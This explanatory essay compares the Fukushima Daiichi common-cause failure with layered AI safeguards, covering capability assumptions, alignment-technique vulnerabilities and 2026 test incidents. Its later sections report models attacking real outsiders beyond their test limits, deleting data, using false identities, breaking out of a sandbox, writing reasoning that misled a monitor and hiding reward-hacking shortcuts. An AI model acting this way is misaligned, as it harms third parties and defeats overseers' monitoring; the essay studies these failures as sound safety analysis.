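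The IAEA adopted a similar principle in its revised design standard of 2016. Under the standard, designers should leave enough margin above the design hazard to avoid cliff-edge effects. The equipment ultimately needed to prevent a large or early radioactive release should also be protected against natural events beyond that hazard. The standard doesn't specify how large either margin should be, and it binds a country only if the country writes it into its own rules.

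### What stored equipment still depends on

A portable pump stored on a hill is safe from almost any wave, but it cannot cool anything until a crew brings it down, fuels it and connects it. Suppose, for illustration, that the pump, a passable road, a crew, fuel and a dry connection point each have a 95 per cent chance of being available after a flood. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five are available is about 77 per cent. A second pump raises this only to about 81 per cent, because both pumps need the same road, crew, fuel and connection point.

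Drills are a poor guide to the chances of getting mobile equipment working in a disaster, because crews usually hold them with clear roads and a full staff. The NRA outline warns that water on the site can leave debris, wash away foundations and make it harder to get around, and gives this as a reason to keep the site dry. The mobile equipment therefore depends partly on the wall that keeps water out, even though it is meant as a backup if that wall fails. The stress tests were stricter about isolation and required operators to assume that no heavy equipment could reach the site for 72 hours, and no light equipment for the first 24.

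The same problem affects the rules on fuel and distance. A week's fuel would not have lasted through the blackout at Units 1 and 2 of Fukushima Daiichi, which went on for more than nine days. The 100 m separation in the Japanese rules works well against an aircraft crash, which damages one area, but a tsunami can flood a whole seafront. Japan's permanent backup facilities must be far enough from the reactor to survive a terrorist attack, but the NRA requires them to withstand the same design tsunami as the main plant. They can be built on high ground or housed in watertight buildings, though high ground gives much more protection if the tsunami is higher than estimated.

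Since 2011, no tsunami larger than a plant's new design basis has tested any of these measures. In 2013 the NRA set a goal that accidents releasing more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, excluding those caused by terrorist attacks, should happen no more than once in a million years of reactor operation. Japan's 11 running reactors would take about 90,000 years to reach that total. Only a calculation can show whether a plant meets the goal, and for a coastal plant that calculation needs an estimate of how often very large tsunamis occur.

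## The argument that AI safeguards share one assumption about capability

Since 2011, nuclear regulators have asked plants to prepare for the possibility that a flood estimate is wrong. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) may have a similar problem, because they choose and test the layers of safeguards on their most capable systems using an estimate of what those systems can do. If a system is more capable than they estimated, several layers could fail together.

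### Four kinds of safeguard

An AI model is the trained program behind a chatbot or an AI agent. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, plans to prevent its models from causing severe harm. They concentrate on misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, and misalignment, in which the model itself knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Most of their safeguards are of four kinds:

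- Training methods teach the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends.
- Monitoring checks what users ask for and what the model does. A cheap automated monitor looks at everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one.
- Dangerous-capability tests measure whether the model could help with something like a cyberattack.
- Access limits restrict risky abilities to vetted users and protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run a copy. They also confine the model to a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems.

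OpenAI, another leading developer, arranges similar layers by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. The company calls this defence in depth, the term nuclear engineers use.

Developers use capability tests to judge how much protection a model needs, not to block harm directly. A test that understates a model's ability can therefore weaken every other safeguard, much as TEPCO's low flood estimate left doors, panels and batteries without protection from the sea.

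### The argument in four steps

A capability assumption is the level and kind of AI ability against which a developer designed and tested a safeguard. The argument that safeguards share one goes as follows:

1. Developers test each layer on models whose abilities they have measured.
2. The results hold only up to about that level of ability, and only for the kinds of ability that someone thought to test.
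3. If a new model exceeds that level, or has an ability nobody tested for, several layers may fail at once.
4. Developers therefore can't multiply the layers' separate failure rates to get the chance that all of them fail.

The third step is the most open to dispute. Greater ability could weaken each layer. People who rate a model's answers during training may stop noticing its mistakes. Shah and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder as the gap in ability between a model and its overseer widens. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic, warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". A model that is better at hacking may also escape from a sandbox that held its predecessor.

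These failures could happen at different levels of ability, though. A model might write code that fools a monitor long before it could break out of a sandbox. The argument holds only if a gain in ability is large or broad enough to pass several of these limits before anyone strengthens the layers.

The layers can also share weaknesses because developers often use AI models as monitors and testers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines software that AI models write, defend and test, and argues that similar models will miss the same flaws. It cites a finding that models' errors become more correlated as their capability rises. If so, a more capable monitor could be better at its job but less independent of the model it watches.

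### An example with a 2 per cent chance of excess ability

Suppose that a developer has n layers, and that each fails 10 per cent of the time against models like those in its tests. Suppose also that there is a 2 per cent chance that a new model's ability exceeds anything the developer tested the layers against, and that they all fail if it does. If c is the chance of excess ability and q is each layer's ordinary failure rate, the chance that every layer fails is:

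P = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

For four layers this gives 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 2.01 per cent.

| Layers | Chance that all fail, if failures are independent | Chance that all fail, with a 2% chance of excess ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 2.00% |

With four layers, a developer who multiplied the failure rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 200. Adding four more layers would hardly change the total risk, but halving the chance that the AI is more capable than assumed would nearly halve it.

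The reasoning is the same as in the beta-factor model for diesel generators. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, applies it to any two protective barriers and finds that even a small shared cause can dominate the risk when the barriers are otherwise reliable. It suggests making barriers less alike, for example in the physical quantities they measure or the power sources they use.

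The result depends heavily on the assumption that excess ability is certain to defeat every layer. If each layer still had an even chance of working, independently of the others, the total would be about 0.13 per cent for four layers and 0.008 per cent for eight, so extra layers would be well worth having. The 2 per cent figure is also invented. Nuclear engineers can estimate β from decades of generator failures, but AI developers have no comparable record of new models becoming too capable for their safeguards.

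### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) is the most direct study of shared weaknesses. It begins by contrasting two extremes. If ten techniques each fail with a probability of 0.1 and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 0.1, and the other nine techniques add no protection.

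To see where real techniques fall between these extremes, they considered whether each of seven conditions might defeat each of seven ways of making a model's aims safe. The table gives their verdicts for one condition, extreme or sudden gains in capability.

| Technique | How it works | Verdict on capability gains |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training rewards what they prefer | Vulnerable: people can't judge work far beyond their own skill |
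| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | Vulnerable: a large jump could leave the rater far behind the model |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may outperform its supervisor | Vulnerable: today's model may be too weak to supervise the next one |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides, and a person picks the winner | Vulnerable: at some level the person could no longer follow |
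| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside the model linked to concepts such as honesty | Not vulnerable: it acts on whatever drives the behaviour |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger model learns from the combined work | Not vulnerable: the person controls which skills the model learns |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Unclear: a very capable system might develop goals anyway |

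Four of the seven techniques are therefore vulnerable and one is unclear. The full results show which techniques share each weakness.

| Condition | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capability gains are extreme or sudden | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
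| The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes the model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
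| The model carries its safety training over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have almost the same weaknesses, and they are the easiest to add to current models. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is risky. They would often prioritise research on a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest, even if it fails more often. One pairing they favour is debate and representation engineering, which together cover most of the seven conditions.

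The researchers reached these verdicts by judgement, based on the literature, and ran no experiment. They call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". A technique counts as vulnerable if a condition gives it a "non-negligible chance" of failing, so two techniques can share a weakness without always failing together. Some of the reasoning is brief. For example, the researchers expect representation engineering to work at any level of ability because it detects what drives a model's behaviour, but Shah and colleagues describe research on models' internal workings as at an early stage.

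The study's table and text disagree in three places. The text lists capability gains as a weakness of Scientist AI, which would make five vulnerable techniques instead of four. According to the text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. The closing discussion gives early deception as representation engineering's only weakness, although the table and the earlier text also list dangerous generalisation. This omission matters for the favoured pairing of representation engineering with debate, because debate shares that weakness.

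The verdict on capability gains also combines two hazards. Human feedback and debate fail when a model's ability is too far above a person's, however gradually it got there. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fail mainly when the gap between one generation of models and the next is too wide. A slow rise to superhuman ability could therefore defeat human feedback but leave weak-to-strong generalisation working. Similarly, a 9 m tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi would have flooded the seawater pumps but not the switchgear.

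The study covers only techniques that shape the model itself, not monitoring or safety tests. Its results support the view that several training methods could fail together. The wider argument is that monitoring and access limits would fail with them, which the results don't show.

### The premise that capabilities rise smoothly

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind explicitly assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort. They say their safeguards therefore don't have to withstand arbitrarily capable systems. The company can instead prepare for abilities that might plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, and correct its mistakes as it goes.

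They can tolerate some surprises, as long as a jump in ability is:

- not too large, so that a model does not go from useless to reliable at a task in one step;
- not too frequent, so that the company can afford to deal with each one;
- not too general, so that weakness in other abilities still limits what the model can do.

Past progress gives the premise some support. According to Shah and colleagues, performance on a single task almost never leaps from chance to above 90 per cent in one step of scaling. They also cite a 2024 study by Owen, which found that scores on broad tests were predictable to within 20 percentage points when computing power rose tenfold. That is still a wide margin. If a company expects its next model to score 45 per cent and plans stronger safeguards at 60, a forecast 20 points too low would mean the model passed 60 before the safeguards were ready.

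The premise also doesn't limit how fast capabilities rise in calendar time. If AI speeds up AI research, the same smooth rise could take months instead of years, while people would still need as long as before to build and test safeguards. Shah and colleagues expect AI to do much of the safety work in that case. This might let safety work keep up, but it would make the safeguards depend even more on AI systems whose abilities are changing quickly.

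More than one layer of safeguards is timed to the same forecast of model capabilities. For example, the proposal is to improve misuse detection as models get better at hacking, and to strengthen sandboxes before models can copy their own weights to an outside computer. If models gained both abilities sooner than expected, both improvements would come late.

Google DeepMind's premise is in one respect more cautious than the JSCE method, which assumed that the largest earthquake in each region had already happened. The company assumes that its next models will be more capable than any so far, and only has to estimate how much more.

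### Thresholds, margins and models that "can't" do harm

Companies turn such forecasts into rules by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for several dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also sets lower alert thresholds, meant to warn the company if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a safety buffer, and may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up.

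If a model reaches none of the levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to severe harm. This is reasonable if the tests are good and the list of dangers is complete. The list plays the same part as the JSCE table of earthquake sources, since a company is unlikely to test thoroughly for a danger that isn't on it. Google says it keeps looking for other dangers. It also admits it can't always tell in advance which safeguards more advanced models will need, and may choose them only when a model reaches a threshold.

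Anthropic likewise pairs capability thresholds with safeguards, but no longer specifies in detail which tests will be used to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. This limits how long an old assumption about capability can stay in use, provided the company notices that capability has increased.

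OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) said these rules were still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI was rewriting them, after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead.

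On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had foreseen this level of ability and written a rule for it, so Astra was not strictly beyond the design basis. But the company was still changing its rules as Astra approached the threshold, which suggests that defining a threshold in advance is easier than having the right safeguards ready for it.

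Some companies also set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats full safety cases as a goal and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Nuclear safety assessments have not always met a high standard, however. TEPCO estimated that core damage at Unit 1 would occur about once in 26 million years because its assessment left out tsunamis.

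The simplest safety case is an inability argument, that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. It depends on a capability assumption more directly than any other safety case, because it fails entirely once the model gains the ability. Shah and colleagues considered it appropriate for the models of early 2025 but warned that it "may stop applying soon". Anthropic still allows the first safety case for a model that might sabotage its work to "rely heavily on capability limitations", but expects to need monitoring and other evidence as the risk grows. OpenAI can no longer use an inability argument about cyberattacks for Astra.

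The alternatives also rest on assumptions. A company can argue that its monitors would catch a harmful act in time, but the monitors might share the model's faults or collude with it. It can argue that training gave the model good aims, but it has to show that those aims persist in untested situations. Or it can try to understand the model's internal workings well enough to certify the model, which Shah and colleagues say is still a long way off.

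### Who compares AI with Fukushima

Few authors make this comparison. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It names the Fukushima tsunami as a common-cause failure and uses it to argue that AI safeguards should be independent of one another. But it advises against copying nuclear practice in detail. Operators can make a reactor safer by shutting it down, reactors come in a few well-understood designs, and engineers can estimate how often hardware fails. All of this is less true of AI. The paper recommends cybersecurity as a better model, partly because cybersecurity, like AI safety, has to deal with people who search for weak points.

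Other writers take different lessons from nuclear history:

- *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses Japan's regulation before the accident to warn AI companies against following procedures while ignoring "uncomfortable knowledge".
- *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) cites Chernobyl, and argues that developers should build good values into a model from the start instead of adding safety devices afterwards.
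- *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) mentions the seawall and the position of the generators at Fukushima Daiichi, but its subject is the use of AI in nuclear work.
- *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews such comparisons. The safety lessons it collects include risk thresholds, liability and the reporting of incidents.

Dung and Mai mention nuclear safety only as a general example of defence in depth, and they knew of no earlier study of shared weaknesses among AI safety techniques. The detailed comparison below therefore combines ideas that these authors mostly discuss separately.

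| Role | Fukushima Daiichi | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed limit | Official tsunami estimate of 6.1 m | Highest ability on which developers tested the safeguards |
| List of hazards | Earthquake sources in the JSCE table | Dangers for which a company sets thresholds |
| Argument that little protection is needed | A dry site, which the sea will not reach | An inability argument |
| Margin | The gap between 6.1 m and the 10 m ground | The gap between an alert and a critical threshold |
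| Layers | Generators, switchgear, batteries and pumps | Training, monitoring and access limits |
| Event outside the assumption | A flood that reached 14 to 15 m | A model with greater or different abilities than the tests covered |
| Early warning | The 2008 trial calculation of 15.7 m | A test or forecast that shows much higher ability than expected |
| Misleading calculation | Core damage estimates that left out tsunamis | Failure rates multiplied as if they were independent |

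The closest match is between a dry site and an inability argument. In both cases one estimate seems to make further protection unnecessary, so if the estimate is wrong, there is little else to rely on. The layers of protection match less well, because TEPCO's engineers could see from a site plan which equipment stood below a given water level, and they knew water above about 10 m would reach the main buildings. AI developers have no such plan, and nobody has identified a level of ability at which training, monitoring and access limits would all fail.

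## Evidence from AI tests and incidents on whether safeguards fail together

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and a British government institute disclosed that models under test had attacked real people or companies outside the tests. These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether AI safeguards fail together. However, the testers had deliberately switched some safeguards off, and these have to be separated from the ones that failed, because only safeguards that were on can count towards a common-cause failure.

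### Four exercises with an open connection

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The cases involved seven runs, which lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

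Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it, and the model reached a security company's database through one of them. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it recognised that its target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also attacked outsiders, although it tried several times to abandon the task.

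The exercises relied on the false assumption that the practice network was sealed. During such exercises, testers normally switch off the filters that block hacking, which is much safer on a sealed network. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits, but that also matters less if a model can't reach anyone else's systems. The testers told the models they were in a simulation, and this gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. The same outside partner had built all four exercises.

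Anthropic describes two failures, the configuration mistake and the models' misbehaviour. To see how closely they were linked, its researchers edited the evidence the models could see and re-ran them from points just before the attacks. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its restraint therefore depended partly on the information in its setup, so one bad setup weakened both the isolation and the restraint.

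Mythos 5, by contrast, was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when there were clearer signs that the internet was real, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its restraint was already weak, and the open connection exposed that. The internal research model's decision to stop was mostly luck, since it stopped only about 5.5 per cent of the time when Anthropic re-ran that moment.

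Anthropic found that one likely contributor to Mythos 5's weakness was the lack of early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It had trained one version with these exercises and one without. It released the one without, which staff found more usable, and now considers that a mistake. Its tests before release showed only a small decline, within the usual variation. The audit missed the problem because the tests had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. The JSCE method missed the trench off Fukushima for much the same reason, since its list of hazards did not include it.

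### Reasoning that misled a monitor

Anthropic then checked which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. None of these monitors was running during the exercises.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that block hacking | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Classifier that checks each action before it runs | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
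| Review of the record afterwards, including the model's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions; would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions in the attack | Would have caught it, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

The bottom row shows the clearest common cause among the four incidents, because the reasoning that justified the attack would also have defeated a monitor meant to catch it. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this claim and treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic showed the monitor only instructions, actions and results, without the model's reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1 per cent to about 50 per cent.

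People were misled too. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account, treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic later said it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

Even so, none of the three incidents would have got past all three monitors. The action classifier did badly on the internal research model, perhaps because the model's actions looked like an ordinary exercise, and the later review did badly on Mythos 5. The two missed different cases because they checked different things, which is the purpose of using diverse safeguards. But Anthropic doesn't use the filters or the action classifier in hacking tests, because they would flag too much of the permitted work. The tests in which models have the fewest other restraints therefore lack the most useful backups.

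### A test with the internet connected on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July 2026, but it had deliberately connected its models to the internet. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

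AISI had expected models to use the internet to download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, in its own words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Of the 2026 cases, this one most closely matches the capability assumption. AISI left the connection open, had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, and gave no instruction against deceiving people, partly because earlier models with safety training had not clearly needed one. Much of this resulted from a single outdated judgement, just as Fukushima Daiichi had ordinary doors and low switchgear because of one flood estimate.

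Two findings before the incident were reasons to re-examine the internet connection, although neither predicted that a model would target outsiders. A list of UK AISI's publications includes a finding from May that recent models had exceeded AISI's earlier trends for the length of hacking tasks they could complete alone. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, AISI reported cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

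Several other protections worked. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected malicious code opened it on an isolated system. On the last of the four days, a general security alert picked up unusual data leaving the institute, and staff ended every run within an hour. These protections had little in common, so the mistaken judgement about the models did not disable them. The sandbox also kept the models out of AISI's other systems, though this is weak evidence of its strength because no model tried to break out. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

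The runs were not fully separate. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. Testers who treated the runs as independent trials would have misjudged how often a model starts such an attack on its own.

### What changed when the model had better information

In October, UK AISI announced the results of a follow-up study in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave the full account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real.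 They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

After about four additions of information about the target, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But the information made no difference to the attack rate, and with all 16 additions the model still attacked in every sample. Adding a further section prohibiting the attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

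Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap. Still, a developer can't safely use a model's answers about right and wrong as a separate check on its behaviour.

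The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often models would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
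| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. A developer who saw only the zero rate might attribute it to safety training, but it was largely due to the model's limited ability, and that protection would disappear in a more capable model. The rise in rates across OpenAI's three models is consistent with this. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported the rise in September.

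Anthropic's models don't follow the same pattern. Mythos 5.1 is at least as capable as Mythos 5, but it almost never attacked. Either more capable models aren't necessarily less restrained, or the newer models were better at detecting the exercise's purpose.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers use tests to measure a model's abilities, check its safety training and find out whether a fix has worked. All three uses depend on the model behaving in use as it does in the test. A model that recognises a test may attack more freely than it otherwise would because it concludes that nothing around it is real, so the result overstates the danger. It may also hold back because it concludes that someone is checking its conduct, in which case the result understates the danger.

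Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a safety test in only 2 per cent of runs, but identified the test 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models raised it much more often, so the researchers can't say how much of the fall from 60 per cent to almost nothing came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of the test. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32 per cent may therefore be too high, and the researchers left it out of the replay experiment for this reason.

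In Anthropic's own version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. For the newer models these rates are far above AISI's. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. But if a company required a rate below 5 per cent, for example, Opus 5 would pass AISI's test and fail Anthropic's.

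The two sets of tests also share a tool. AISI ran its simulations in Petri, a public version of Anthropic's testing system, and used Opus 5 to simulate the outside world. A flaw in the tool, or a giveaway in Opus 5's writing, could therefore affect both the developer's tests and the government's, though nothing suggests that the shared setup distorted the results.

If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, every safeguard chosen based on such tests could be wrong at once. More tests of the same kind would share this weakness, just as more diesel generators in the same basement would be exposed to the same flood. These studies show that the conditions for such a failure exist, but not that it has happened. Mythos 5 passed Anthropic's audit and then attacked real systems, but it rarely suspected a test, and the audit had left out the relevant situation.

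Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage this, since many training tasks are simulated and a model may learn to assume a simulation when in doubt. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says that nothing is real.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Much of this evidence comes from reading what AI models write while they work, but a training error can make that writing less informative. Google described one such error in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Models sometimes earn a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning,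 so the model could avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by not mentioning it.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

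If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that looked for the telltale words would have found fewer shortcuts even though the total had risen.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because the comparison covers only mentions.

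Monitors that read the model's reasoning depended on it remaining an honest record during training, and it did not. Checks on the finished work did not depend on this, and Google could still find signs of the silent shortcuts in the solutions. The run was small and contributed to no production model. Google cites the run as a reason for its usual policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

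### Common causes and single faults

Only some of these cases count as common-cause failures. The table also includes an OpenAI incident, disclosed on 21 July, in which several models broke out of an isolated test environment.

| Case | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's exercise | Two separate faults | The connection was open by mistake, and the model's restraint was weak even with better information |
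| Mythos 5's reasoning and the later review | Common cause, shown only in a retrospective test | The same false conclusion justified the attack and persuaded the monitor |
| Opus 4.7 | Partly common cause | The faulty setup opened the network and also misled the model about its target |
| AISI's incident | Common cause for several missing precautions | One outdated view of what models would do lay behind them; unrelated protections held |
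| Google's training run | Common cause, on a small scale | A penalty meant to improve behaviour also damaged the evidence that monitors use |
| OpenAI's incident | A capability that defeated one layer | The models found a way out of the sandbox |
| Recognition of tests | Possible common cause | It could undermine many tests together, but nobody has shown that it did |

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the incidents as one phenomenon. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports his view that the developers' and AISI's containment failed in different ways, and that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". He is right that monitoring was missing, but several organisations making the same mistake is not a common-cause failure like the one at Fukushima Daiichi.

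Models' growing ability was the main cause in only two of these cases, OpenAI's and AISI's. The others came from a wrong belief about a network or from relying on a model's account of its own actions. This is consistent with Dung and Mai's view that AI safety techniques share several weaknesses besides vulnerability to sudden gains in capability. Flawed training may be another. When Anthropic simulated a simplified form of the OpenAI attack, none of eight ordinary Claude models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to take shortcuts did so in 38 per cent of runs.

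These cases all did far less harm than Fukushima. AISI found no real-world harm from its incident, and Google's training run affected nobody outside the company. Anthropic's models gained access to several organisations' systems, and one of the models deleted records.

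## The case that AI safeguards can be layered despite the comparison

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, online by July 2025, lists nuclear power, aerospace and autonomous vehicles as fields whose layered safety the company draws on. OpenAI stacks its safeguards so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". Others who work on AI safety share this confidence in layers. Few of them mention Fukushima, but we can use the accident to test several of their arguments.

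### The optimists' position

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive in a single jump. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that it can make the next one safe by learning from the current one. It therefore releases models in stages, studies how people use them and revises its safeguards, though it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, considers OpenAI's document strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagrees with several of them.

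Google DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues, also combines several techniques, and Dung and Mai note that its discussion of misuse explicitly appeals to defence in depth. They also cite Neel Nanda, who argued in 2025 that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is best seen as one layer among several. On that view, interpretability can be useful by catching some failures that the other layers miss, even if it can't prove a model safe.

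Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is even more hopeful. Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, argues that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because current methods seemed likely to be enough, and that David Dalrymple, of a British government research agency, cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent.

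Even the lower estimate is very large by the standards of nuclear safety. Confidence in today's models also doesn't always extend to later ones. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", but he says so in an essay called *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

### Retesting with every new model

The tsunami height in Fukushima Daiichi's licence went unchanged for 45 years, but AI developers release new models every few months and can test each one and its safeguards beforehand. Leike expects the transition from today's models to automated researchers to be gradual enough for safeguards to develop at the same pace. OpenAI made revision part of its Preparedness Framework so that the company would not keep using obsolete methods.

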